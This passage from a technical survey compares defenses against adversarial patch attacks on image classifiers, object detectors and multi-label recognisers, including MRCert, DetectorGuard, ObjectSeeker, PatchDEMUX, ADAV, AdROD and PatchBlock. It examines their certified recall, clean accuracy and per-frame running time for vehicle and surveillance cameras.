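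They also attacked 500 ImageNet images with actual patches, optimized against the undefended classifier. Of the patched images that this classifier got wrong, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% at a patch width of 16 pixels and 24.8% at 32. PatchCURE certified none, as the theory predicts, but it was more accurate overall, with 62.2% accuracy on 32-pixel patches compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

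A certificate means only that a patch has not changed the label, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if the network would have misclassified the clean image.

Checking four masks at once can require far more passes than checking two. PatchCleanser's 36 masks form 66,711 combinations of up to four, compared with 666 of up to two. MRCert avoids most of this work by using PatchCURE's narrow strips. For a 32-pixel patch, it then needs only 12 masks, which form 793 combinations, and it runs only the last six layers for each combination.

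MRCert took 34 hours to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one Nvidia 3090 GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues consider this comparable to the 38 to 40 hours they cite for PatchCleanser. But PatchCleanser's developers run certification once on a test set, while a camera using MRCert would have to run it on every image that needs a certificate.

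## What does a guarantee cost for object detection and multi-label recognition?

A certified classifier protects one label per image, but a detector returns a list of labeled boxes, and a mask can change that list just by covering an object. One masked copy of a street photograph may yield four people and another three because the second mask covered someone. PatchCleanser's test checks whether the masked copies agree, so it doesn't carry over to detectors. A patch can also make a detector miss objects the patch doesn't touch, because detectors use the surroundings as evidence.

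Two certified detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, avoid this problem by keeping the ordinary detector's boxes and looking only for objects it missed. Both lose about one point of clean AP. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the computation, while ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. Neither certifies more than about a quarter of the objects if the patch can be on the object.

### What the proof covers

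The certificate applies to a single object, so a defense can protect the car in a photograph but not the cyclist next to it. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, certify an object if, for every allowed patch, the defense either reports a box that covers part of the object or raises an alarm. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, do without the alarm. They require a box B with the correct class that covers more than a share T of the object's true box G:

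|G ∩ B| / |G| > T

In the main tests, T is zero, so any overlap is enough. Certified recall is the share of annotated objects for which the proof succeeds. This share depends on the detector's confidence threshold, so both papers report it at a threshold where the detector finds 80% of the objects in clean PASCAL VOC images, or 60% in clean COCO images.

Both guarantees cover only hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal argue that hiding attacks matter most, since a car still brakes if it misclassifies another car as a pedestrian, but not if it detects nothing. For appearing attacks, they suggest reclassifying the contents of each box with a robust classifier, but they have no proof for this step.

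A box covering the whole image would also satisfy the condition for every object of its class. A defense could therefore replace each alarm with one image-sized box per class and keep the same certified recall, although these boxes would be useless for steering a car.

### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside BagNet-33, a network related to the one in PatchGuard. Each of its features depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, BagNet-33 produces a grid of 48 by 48 features. By PatchGuard's formula, a 32-pixel patch can reach at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1) / 8⌉ = 8 features along each axis, or 64 of 2,304. The defense then works in four steps:

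1. Slide a window of 8 by 8 features over the grid and compute a score for each object class and for "background" in every window.
2. At each grid position, add up the scores from all windows that contain it, and mark the position if the highest object score exceeds a threshold.
3. Erase the marks inside every box that the ordinary detector reported.
4. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, raise an alarm. Otherwise, return the detector's boxes unchanged.

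If BagNet-33 misses an object in a clean image, DetectorGuard still keeps the detector's box. But marking an object where there is only background can cause a false alarm, so Xiang and Mittal set the threshold high enough to make this rare.

The proof relies on setting all negative scores to zero, so that an attacker trying to hide an object from BagNet-33 can only erase the evidence in the features the patch reaches. For each patch position, Xiang and Mittal remove that evidence and check whether the remaining evidence still produces a cluster inside the object's true box. If it does, hiding the object from the ordinary detector leaves the cluster without a box and triggers the alarm. An attacker could plant a false box over the cluster, but that box would also cover part of the object. However, an attacker can raise the scores without limit, so it is probably easy to force an alarm on every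 frame.

DetectorGuard lowered YOLOv4's clean AP from 92.9% to 92.4% on VOC and from 73.6% to 73.4% on COCO. It raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images. On one GPU, processing an image took 102.7 ms on VOC, including 54.0 ms for the detector and 48.5 ms for BagNet-33, and 120.7 ms on COCO. Running the two networks in parallel on two GPUs reduces these times to 54.2 ms on VOC and 65.5 ms on COCO.

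BagNet-33 limits how many objects DetectorGuard can certify. Against a 32-pixel patch far from the object, it certified 24.6% of VOC objects with YOLOv4 and only 28.6% with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images.

### ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker needs no second network. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the defense runs the detector once with each part masked. That takes 4k runs, plus one on the unmasked image. With the standard setting of 30 lines in each direction, the total is 121 runs.

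Suppose a pedestrian wears a patch on the chest. A mask that hides everything above a horizontal line just below the patch leaves the legs visible, and the detector may still recognize a person from them. A mask that hides everything below a line just above the patch leaves the head visible, and masks that end at vertical lines on either side of the patch each leave one arm visible. The detector has to recognize the person from at least one of these views.

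The same pedestrian can appear in dozens of masked copies, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked image. On a clean image, this removes most of the boxes from masked copies. ObjectSeeker then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and replaces each group with one box that encloses it.

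The attacker controls the unmasked image, and could plant a box there to get a correct one discarded. The proof allows for this. Let B be a box that the detector finds with the patch fully masked. A planted box has to cover more than 60% of B to remove it, so it must itself cover at least this share of the object:

(0.6 · |B| − |B outside G|) / |G|

For example, suppose B has an area of 100, 10 of it outside the object, and the object's true box has an area of 200. The planted box covers more than 60 units of B, and at least 50 of those are on the object, so ObjectSeeker still reports a box covering at least a quarter of the object. Merging boxes can only increase the coverage. ObjectSeeker certifies an object if the detector finds a suitable B for every possible patch position.

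The lines don't depend on the patch's size or shape, whereas PatchCleanser's masks have to match the largest patch expected. When Xiang and colleagues changed the patch from a square to rectangles with aspect ratios up to 16 to 1, certified recall on VOC hardly changed for patches away from the object, and stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches on it.

### Certified recall and running time

The table gives results from *ObjectSeeker* for the detector YOLOR and one square patch that covers 1% of the image. A patch counts as "distant" if it is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's width and height, and as "on the object" if any of it lies inside the true box. ObjectSeeker's figures are for guarantees that include the object's class, which DetectorGuard cannot guarantee.

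| Dataset and defense | Clean AP (%) | Certified recall, distant patch (%) | Nearby patch (%) | Patch on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, none | 94.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, none | 70.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

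If the attacker can choose any position, the last column applies, because a patch on the object is always the hardest case. The last column also applies to the cardboard patches that people hold in front of their bodies. Small objects are part of the problem. In COCO, 47.2% of objects cover less than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% in VOC. The patch can hide objects this small completely, and no defense could then find them.

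Certified recall also falls when the detected box must cover more than a small part of the object. Averaged over all values of the required share T, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for distant patches, 25.7% for nearby ones and 4.35% for patches on the object. Another version of ObjectSeeker guarantees a box whose intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. It works only against distant patches, for which it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects.

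On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, ObjectSeeker lowered clean AP from 93.2% to 92.9%. It certified 82.3% of objects against a distant patch, such as a poster beside the road, but only 10.3% against a patch on the object. DetectorGuard certified 24.2% and 0.7%, respectively.

DetectorGuard's false alarms would be more of a nuisance than its clean AP suggests. With YOLOR, it raised a false alarm on 2.4% of clean COCO images. If video frames behaved like separate photographs, a camera running at 30 frames per second would have a false alarm about every 1.4 seconds. On KITTI the rate was 0.2%, which would mean one about every 17 seconds.

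ObjectSeeker has no alarms, but it is much slower. With 10 lines in each direction, or 41 detector runs, it took 770.6 ms per VOC image on one Nvidia RTX A4000, or about 19 ms per run. At that rate, the 121 runs of the standard setting would take about 2.3 seconds. COCO requires the same number of runs. Using eight GPUs reduced the time with 10 lines to 117.4 ms, and also reducing the image width from 1,280 to 640 pixels brought it down to 39.6 ms. Certified recall, apparently for distant patches, fell only from 58.8% to 58.4% at 640 pixels, but it dropped to 41.2% at 320 pixels.

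Certified recall for distant patches was 58.9% with 30 lines, so the 80 additional runs probably help mainly against patches closer to the object. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when less than 20 times the computation of the detector alone is available.

### Several labels without boxes

A multi-label classifier names the kinds of objects in an image but doesn't locate them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies such a classifier by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a bicycle?", and applying PatchCleanser's double masking to each one. Unlike the two certified detectors, PatchDEMUX can also certify that a class is absent, so its guarantee limits false labels as well as missed ones.

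For each image, the certificate gives the number of labels that PatchDEMUX is guaranteed to get right whatever the patch contains. All other labels count as errors. Certified precision is the number of present classes with a certificate, divided by that number plus the number of absent classes without one. Certified recall is the number of present classes with a certificate, divided by the number of all present classes. Varying the confidence threshold gives a certified AP, as with ordinary precision and recall.

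This calculation is pessimistic because it lets the attacker defeat each class from a different position. In one example, a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, but only a patch near the top could hide the people. A single patch can't be in both places, so the model still recognizes at least one of the three classes. Jacob and colleagues therefore count the classes at risk for each patch position and use the worst total. This raised certified AP on COCO from 41.8% to 44.9% without any change to the defense.

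These results are for a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image:

| Dataset | Clean AP, undefended (%) | Clean AP, PatchDEMUX (%) | Certified AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9 |
| VOC | 96.1 | 92.6 | 56.0 |

At a clean recall of 75% on COCO, precision fell from 96.1% to 87.8%. At a certified recall of 50%, certified precision was 56.0%, so nearly half of the reported labels could be wrong under the worst patch.

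PatchDEMUX loses far more clean AP than the two certified detectors, probably because of PatchCleanser's second round. Suppose one of the 36 masks covers a distant traffic light in a clean photograph. The classifier detects the traffic light under the other 35 masks but not under that one. The second round keeps that mask in place and adds the others in turn. The traffic light stays hidden, so every prediction is still "no traffic light", and PatchCleanser outputs that result. A small object can therefore disappear from the output without any attack, unless the classifier can infer it from the surroundings. This matters less on ImageNet, where the object usually fills much of the picture.

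PatchDEMUX took a median of 5,669 ms per COCO image, compared with 31 ms for the undefended classifier. One forward pass gives predictions for all 80 classes, so PatchDEMUX saves and reuses them. Protecting a single class took 1,451 ms, about a quarter as long. Protecting all 80 takes longer because a mask needs a second round if the prediction for even one class differs from the majority prediction for that class.

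Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced the time to 1,892 ms and lowered clean and certified AP by no more than 2 points. Using four masks reduced the time to 317 ms, but in tests without special training, clean AP was 5 points lower than with 36 masks. In the same tests, increasing the patch size from 2% to 8% of the image reduced clean AP from 83.8% to 80.1% and certified AP from 38.0% to 19.7%.

### A direct comparison with empirical defenses

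Zheng and colleagues included both certified detectors in one of their tests, with a limited number of T-SEA patches per image. The table gives measured AP for people, in percent.

| Defense | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 | 71.03 |
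| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 | 70.04 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 67.35 | 65.62 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 85.92 | 84.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 | 83.57 |

NutNet scored 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3 with one patch, and needs one detector run instead of 121. ObjectSeeker may score low partly because AP counts a box only if it overlaps enough with the true one. If the detector recognizes a person from the legs alone, its box may satisfy the certificate but still count as an error.

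DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret. The defense returns either the detector's original boxes or an alarm, so it can't repair a missed detection. Its score could rise from 32.20 to 68.50 only if Zheng and colleagues gave some credit for alarms.

None of these scores is a guarantee, even for the certified defenses, because they come from a single attack that was not designed to defeat the defenses. ObjectSeeker's guarantee is its certified recall, which is much smaller because it counts an object only if every patch at every position fails. Measured AP and certified recall can't be compared point by point, since AP penalizes false boxes and certified recall does not.

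NutNet has no certified recall, and adaptive attacks bypass it fairly easily. But ObjectSeeker's guarantee leaves more than 80% of VOC objects unprotected against a patch worn on the body. The case for ObjectSeeker is stronger when an attacker can't reach the object and has to put the patch elsewhere in the scene.

### More than one patch

A second patch barely changed the measured scores of the certified detectors, but it greatly increases the computation required for ObjectSeeker's guarantee. A single mask may not hide both patches and leave the object visible, so the defense has to combine masks. Zheng and colleagues describe the growth in computation as exponential, which is true if a program tries every combination, since 40 masks give 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples.

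Many of these combinations are duplicates, however. Every combination leaves either a rectangle or nothing visible, and a rectangle has only four sides. With 10 lines in each direction, two masks can leave 90 different strips between parallel lines and 400 different corner regions. Adding the 40 single masks and the unmasked image gives 531 detector runs. The same reasoning gives the other totals:

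| Patches | Detector runs, 10 lines each way | Detector runs, 30 lines each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 121 |
| 2 | 531 | 4,591 |
| 3 | 2,331 | 56,791 |
| 4 or more | 4,356 | 246,016 |

The growth stops at four patches. But at 19 ms per run, even two patches would take about 10 seconds per image with 10 lines and nearly 90 seconds with 30.

Xiang and colleagues tested the version with 10 lines on 200 VOC images, using two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image. Clean AP was 94.4%, the same as without a defense. Certified recall was 51.7% for distant patches, 24.6% for nearby ones and 5.1% for patches on the object. They checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of patch positions, so these figures are estimates rather than complete proofs.

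DetectorGuard's four steps take the same time for any number of patches. Additional patches only erase more of BagNet-33's evidence, so fewer objects get a certificate. For PatchDEMUX, as for PatchCleanser, a second patch would increase the first round to 666 forward passes, or about 21 seconds per image.

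## Which defenses keep up with a vehicle's cameras?

Few of the defenses described so far can process every frame from a moving vehicle in time. Retraining adds no time per frame, and a simple texture filter such as LGS can run in about 10 ms. Diffusion models and the certified detector ObjectSeeker take from a third of a second to many seconds. Conditional defenses run a quick check on every frame and a slower repair only when the check finds something suspicious. In normal driving they can be almost as fast as an undefended detector, but they slow down under attack, and an attacker may be able to slow them down on purpose.

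### What driving adds

A vehicle keeps moving while the defense runs, so the defense must process each frame within a time limit. *RACF* (2026) counts late braking as a failure in its stop-sign trials. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit on a real test vehicle. To test the driving software, the researchers distorted sensor data on the onboard computer, and they ruled out any camera distortion that took 33 ms or longer to apply.

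A vehicle also has several cameras. Waymo (2024) lists 13 for its sixth-generation driverless system. One processor applying a 10 ms filter to 13 images in turn would need 130 ms. The images can also be very large. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera sensor, which has about 41 times as many pixels as a typical detector input of 640 by 640. Shrinking the image saves time but leaves few pixels for distant objects.

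High resolution also makes patches harder to find. In tests from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, NAPGuard's average precision (AP) in locating patches was 50% lower on high-resolution driving images than on INRIA-Person, and 80% lower by the stricter AP measure.

Lidar and radar can limit the harm from a patch, because a printed pattern doesn't change an object's shape or distance. They may still detect a pedestrian the camera misses, but they can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

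Unlike a single photograph, video lets a defense check each frame against earlier ones. A car that was 20 meters ahead half a second ago should still be nearby, so its sudden disappearance is a sign that something is wrong.

### Defenses that do the same work on every frame

Wu and colleagues compared several defenses on the YOLO-small detector. In the table, attack success is the share of frames in which the detector missed, misclassified or badly misplaced the patched object. The attacker optimized the patches against the undefended detector.

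| Defense | Clean mAP | Attack success, stop sign (%) | Attack success, car (%) | Time (detector alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 72.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| Retraining on patched stop signs | 0.539 | 19.0 | 61.4 | 1.0 |
| LGS | 0.472 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.537 | 75.1 | 89.5 | 6.7 |
| AdROD, always on | 0.541 | 19.5 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
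| ObjectSeeker | 0.557 | 65.1 | 91.3 | 96.6 |

The detector alone takes about 15 ms on the Jetson AGX Xavier. At these ratios, only retraining and LGS would fit into 33 ms. SAC would take about 84 ms and ObjectSeeker 1.4 seconds. Retraining added no time per frame and protected stop signs as well as AdROD did. It protected cars, which were not included in the retraining, much less.

These tests use separate images. In a closed-loop test, the driving software's decisions move the vehicle and so determine what the camera captures next. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LGS this way in a driving simulator. The filter added 10.7 ms per frame, which they consider acceptable at 20 frames per second. It gave little protection, reducing the attack's successes from 13 of 14 routes to 9. On the four routes where LGS made a difference, the attack failed only near the end.

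The filter settings may explain part of this result. The team blurred busy regions with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 0.2. If that is in pixels, as is usual, an adjacent pixel gets about four millionths of the central pixel's weight, so the filter hardly changes the image. This fits the team's finding that the average gradient in the patch area was still 10.3 times that of the background after filtering. A stronger filter would take about the same time but would probably remove more ordinary detail, and LGS already had the lowest clean mAP in the table.

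Sun and colleagues rule out the diffusion defense DiffPure for driving because it takes about 200 ms per frame. That figure is optimistic, since the fastest DiffPure setting described earlier took about 2 seconds.

### Average time and worst case

For a conditional defense, the average time per frame is

b + c + q · r,

where b is the time for the detector, c the time for the check, q the share of frames that the check finds suspicious, and r the time for a repair. Since most frames have no patch, q depends mainly on the false alarm rate. A conditional defense can also preserve clean accuracy, because it leaves frames alone unless they look suspicious.

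The timings of RECLAIM, the robot-arm defense from Zhu and colleagues, illustrate the formula. Ordinary control steps take 263 ms, steps with a full examination of the scene take 5,854 ms, and the average is 549 ms, so

q = (549 − 263) / (5,854 − 263) = 5.1%.

This matches the schedule of one full examination every 20 steps. The share is slightly above 5%, probably because each task begins with a full examination and can end before the next one is due. A robot arm can often wait six seconds for a slow step, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 81 meters in that time.

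The fixed schedule prevents an attacker from making the full examinations more frequent, but a patch that appears just after one of them can go unexamined for 19 ordinary steps, or about five seconds. Running the full examination at every step would not solve this. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, without the defense's memory of earlier choices, the robot completed 4.2% of its tasks under attack, compared with 52.9% for the normal version.

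RECLAIM also lowers success rates when no patch is present. On clean images, overall success fell only from 68.75% to 67.5%, but success on the longest tasks fell from 50% to 30%.

If a suspected patch triggers the repair, the attacker influences q, and the worst case is b + c plus the longest possible repair. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that try to slow a model down. A model that adapts its computation to the input saves time on average, but an attacker can cancel the saving with inputs that trigger the slow path. The model's answers may stay correct, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss the attack.

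Undefended detectors can have this weakness too. A detector typically removes duplicates by comparing its candidate boxes with one another, which takes time roughly proportional to the square of the number of boxes. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) reports attacks that slowed detection to 13 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, and a defense that restored it to 43.

According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slower model causes a failure depends on the spare time before the deadline, any limits on the computation, the buildup of unfinished work, and what the vehicle does when a result is late. They recommend a work budget, which limits how much work may enter a computationally heavy stage. Limiting only the number of results that come out would not help, because the stage has already done the computation by then.

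### ADAV

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, a conditional defense for driving video. It runs on YOLOv5s, which computes 25,200 candidate boxes for each image before discarding the weak ones. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between this complete output and the output from half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 between a clean frame and a patched one.

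If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV repairs the frame:

1. Run a backward pass to find out how strongly each pixel contributes to the difference. This technique is called gradient attribution.
2. Add up the contributions in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, and mark the squares whose totals are unusually high for that image.
3. Paint the marked squares a neutral color and run the detector again.

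ADAV stores the new output as a reference for later frames. Mu tested it on 100 dashcam videos from BDD100K and on copies of those videos with a moving patch pasted in. The measurements come from an Nvidia T4, a data-center GPU. A universal defense frame is a fixed border of pixels, optimized in advance to counteract patches.

| Defense | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Frames per second, clean | Frames per second, attacked |
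|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.38 | 0.30 | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.41 | 0.23 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal defense frame | 0.43 | 0.20 | 63 | 62 |
| ADAV | 0.44 | 0.36 | 56 | 20 |

ADAV was better than LGS on both kinds of video and lost a quarter as much clean mAP. On clean video it took 17.9 ms per frame, about 2 ms longer than the detector alone. Under attack it averaged 50 ms per frame. BDD100K's cameras record 30 frames per second, so at that speed ADAV would fall behind by ten frames every second unless the vehicle skipped every third frame.

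The check's accuracy was 0.88 when the patch was more than 0.8 times its original width and 0.67 when it was smaller. ADAV flagged 95% of frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a small one. The "small" patches include sizes that are normal in most other tests. At 0.8 times its original width, the patch covers about 6% of a 640-by-640 image, whereas the usual test patch for classifiers covers 2%.

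ADAV may raise false alarms more often than its speed on clean video suggests. In the test with large patches, 83% of the frames it flagged had a patch. Combined with its accuracy of 0.88 and detection rate of 95%, this implies that it flagged nearly a fifth of the clean frames in that test. If it repaired a fifth of all clean frames, it would run at about 45 frames per second, not 56. The clean videos used for timing probably caused fewer false alarms.

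The reference frames are another weak point. If the check misses a patch, ADAV stores the attacked output as if it were clean. Half a second later, it compares that output with the output from another attacked frame, and the two may agree. This could easily happen on a real road, where a patch on a sign looks small at first and larger as the car approaches.

The patch in these tests was also meant to hide every object in the scene. A patch that hides only the stop sign it is attached to would change far fewer of the 25,200 boxes, so the check would probably be less likely to detect it. Mu did not test patches designed to get past ADAV.

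### AdROD

AdROD from Wu and colleagues makes attacks harder by changing the detector from frame to frame. A HyperNetwork, which is a network that generates weights for another network, turns random numbers into small changes to the detector. If a layer has the weight matrix Θ, the HyperNetwork generates two thin matrices B and A, and the new weights are

Θ′ = Θ + BA.

A HyperNetwork that generates B and A needs about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for one that generates complete weights. Each generated detector also receives a scrambled image, in which the pixels within each 4-by-4 block are rearranged in an order derived from the same random numbers. An attacker who knows the whole design still can't predict which detectors will process the next frame.

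The always-on version runs ten generated detectors on every frame and reaches only 5.4 frames per second on the Xavier. The on-demand version normally runs only the original detector and a tracker that predicts each object's next position. Objects that drive away or leave the picture usually shrink before they vanish. If an object disappears without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, AdROD runs generated detectors one at a time until they have found every lost object or ten have run.

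With k generated detectors, a frame takes 1.21k + 1.03 times as long as with the original detector alone. At 15 ms per detector run, this gives:

| Generated detectors | Time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 52 |
| 4 | 88 |
| 5 | 106 |
| 10 | 196 |

One generated detector takes all the time available for a frame at 30 frames per second, and two take too long at 20. The average speed under attack was 13.9 frames per second, which Wu and colleagues say meets a 100 ms deadline. The average does meet it, but a frame that needs five or more generated detectors is late. The delay is longest when the defense fails, because all ten generated detectors run without finding the lost object and the frame takes about twice the permitted time. After repeated failures, AdROD issues a warning and switches the generated detectors off.

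The detector sometimes briefly reports an object that doesn't exist, and losing that object can also trigger the extra work. An attacker could try to cause this with an appearing attack. Limiting AdROD to four generated detectors would keep every frame below 100 ms, but it might miss objects that a fifth would have found.

AdROD worked well in an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 meters and in 100% at 4 to 8 meters. Over the whole approach, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the always-on version of AdROD and 5.8% with the on-demand version. AdROD was less effective on recordings from an independent vehicle-security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. The attack's success rate fell from 72–76% to 22–31% with the always-on version and to about 34% with the on-demand version.

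Wu and colleagues also simulated a car that has to stop at a sign with a patch. With perception running 20 times per second, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, but the on-demand version occasionally missed one at 40 km/h. When perception ran 5 to 10 times per second, the on-demand version missed more stops at 40 km/h, while the always-on version still missed none.

The waiting period probably explains this. Three frames take 0.15 seconds at 20 frames per second but 0.6 seconds at 5, and a car at 40 km/h travels 6.7 meters in 0.6 seconds. The slower defense can therefore be safer at higher speeds, provided the vehicle can tolerate its delay. On the Xavier, each of the slower defense's results arrives almost 0.2 seconds late, and the car travels another 2 meters in that time.

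The on-demand version can't react to an object that the detector has never detected. If a patch keeps a sign hidden from the moment it comes into view, there is no track to lose, so the generated detectors never run. Wu and colleagues suggest running them periodically as a fallback, but that would add regular slow frames, as in RECLAIM.

### Certified detection on demand

*ARES* (2025) applies the conditional approach to certified detection. Its framework normally runs a fast detector and, when it detects an attack, switches to a certifiably robust one that needs more computation. The design comes from mixed-criticality systems, which run tasks of differing importance on shared hardware and prioritize the essential ones in an emergency.

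ARES also includes a schedulability analysis, which checks in advance whether every task on the shared computer will meet its deadline, including during the switch between detectors. Because the analysis considers each deadline separately, it can reveal missed deadlines that an average would hide. In tests with randomly generated task sets, ARES improved schedulability by 40.8% to 62.9% over the baseline.

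ARES processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline, which apparently used the robust detector all the time. The gain depends heavily on how rarely the system switches to the robust detector. If ObjectSeeker takes 96.6 times as long as the detector alone, as in the AdROD tests, then using it on one frame in ten would be about nine times as fast as using it on every frame. Each frame that ObjectSeeker processes would still take 1.4 seconds on the Xavier, so it would miss a 100 ms deadline even if the scheduler gave the robust detector priority over other tasks.

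Switching also weakens the guarantee. If the attack detector misses a patch, the vehicle keeps using the ordinary detector, and the certificate doesn't apply to that frame. The whole system is certified only if the attack detector is proven to detect every allowed patch. DetectorGuard's alarm has such a proof, but only for the objects it can certify.

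## Which defenses suit surveillance cameras and small embedded computers?

A surveillance camera allows a defense more time than a vehicle does. A guard can still respond to an alarm that arrives two seconds late, a person on foot stays in view for many frames, and investigators can re-examine a recording the next day. However, one processor often serves many cameras, so the more time a defense adds to each frame, the fewer cameras the processor can handle. The cameras also run day and night, so even a very low false alarm rate can produce thousands of alarms a day. Retrained detectors therefore suit live video better, because they add no time per frame. Slower defenses are practical only for selected frames and recordings.

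### Cameras per processor

NVIDIA's *DS Performance* reports that PeopleNet, a person detector, processes 250 frames per second on the GPU of an Orin Nano and 976 on that of the larger AGX Orin. Both are small computers in NVIDIA's Jetson line. NVIDIA says its performance figures cover everything from receiving and decoding the video to running the model.

If the detector takes t milliseconds per frame and a defense adds d milliseconds on the same GPU, the number of cameras it can serve at r frames per second is

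1,000 / (r · (t + d)),

rounded down. On the Orin Nano, t is 4 ms, so the detector alone can serve eight cameras at 30 frames per second.

| Added time per frame (ms) | Orin Nano, 30 frames/s | AGX Orin, 30 frames/s | Orin Nano, 5 frames/s | AGX Orin, 5 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 50 | 195 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 33 | 66 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The columns for 5 frames per second are valid only if the computer can decode that many videos. In tests on other machines, NutNet added about 2 ms per frame, LGS about 10 ms and AntiStyler about 50 ms. All three would probably take longer on a Jetson.

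The detector alone takes only about 1 ms per frame on the AGX Orin, so a defense that adds 2 ms triples the time per frame and cuts the number of cameras the device can support by two-thirds. The AGX Orin can also run PeopleNet on a dedicated accelerator at 330 frames per second, which is enough for 11 cameras and leaves the GPU about 3 ms per frame to run a defense.

Skipping frames without motion also saves time. In a 2024/2025 master's thesis, Caroli put a motion filter in front of the detector on an Orin Nano Super that monitors several cameras for intruders. The filter uses background subtraction, which compares each frame with a model of the empty scene. If a tenth of all frames showed motion, the detector and a defense that adds 50 ms would together take an average of 5.4 ms per frame, and an Orin Nano could serve six cameras instead of none. When every frame shows motion, a backlog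 builds up, and one minute of video from a single camera would take 97 seconds to process. That delay is often acceptable for surveillance but not for driving.

### PatchBlock

PatchBlock, the defense by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is designed for small computers like these. It runs on the CPU, so it doesn't compete with the detector for the GPU. It works in three steps:

1. Slide a window of 50 pixels over the image to cut it into overlapping chunks.
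2. Look for unusual chunks using mutual information and an isolation forest.
3. Simplify the most unusual chunks and put them back into the image.

Like PAD, PatchBlock computes the mutual information between neighboring parts of the image, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues found to be abnormally high where there was a patch. It also uses an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the chunks of the image into two groups. A chunk unlike the rest ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. Ordinary isolation forests split at random, but PatchBlock saves time by looking for splits that produce two groups with very different averages and little variation within each.

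The third step uses singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. PatchBlock keeps enough of the strongest patterns to retain 85% to 90% of the information and drops the rest. It always treats a fixed share of the chunks, apparently 1%, as unusual, so it alters even images without a patch.

The table shows results on the laptop, in percent. The classifiers were tested against the patch from Brown and colleagues, and the YOLOv4 detector against the patch from Thys and colleagues.

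| Model and dataset | Clean, undefended | Patched, undefended | Patched, PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 75.4 | 0.45 | 62.05 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 79.45 | 3.0 | 68.65 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 83.85 | 0.0 | 77.90 |
| YOLOv4, INRIA-Person | 100 | 14.28 | 92.86 |
| YOLOv4, CASIA | 100 | 17.07 | 100 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe PatchBlock's loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but the clean scores in their tables appear to come from the undefended models, so they don't show how much accuracy the defense loses on ordinary images. The experiments also use standard patches rather than patches optimized against PatchBlock.

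The person detection results may come from very few examples. The INRIA-Person scores are identical on all three computers and match the fractions 2/14 and 13/14. If the test had only 14 cases, one more miss would lower the score by 7 points.

PatchBlock took 0.326 seconds per INRIA-Person image on the laptop, 0.782 on a Jetson Orin and 1.384 on an Orin Nano. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call these times "within feasible limits for real-time applications", but a camera recording 30 frames per second allows only 33 ms to process each frame. It would record about 10 new frames while the laptop processes one, and about 42 while the Orin Nano does.

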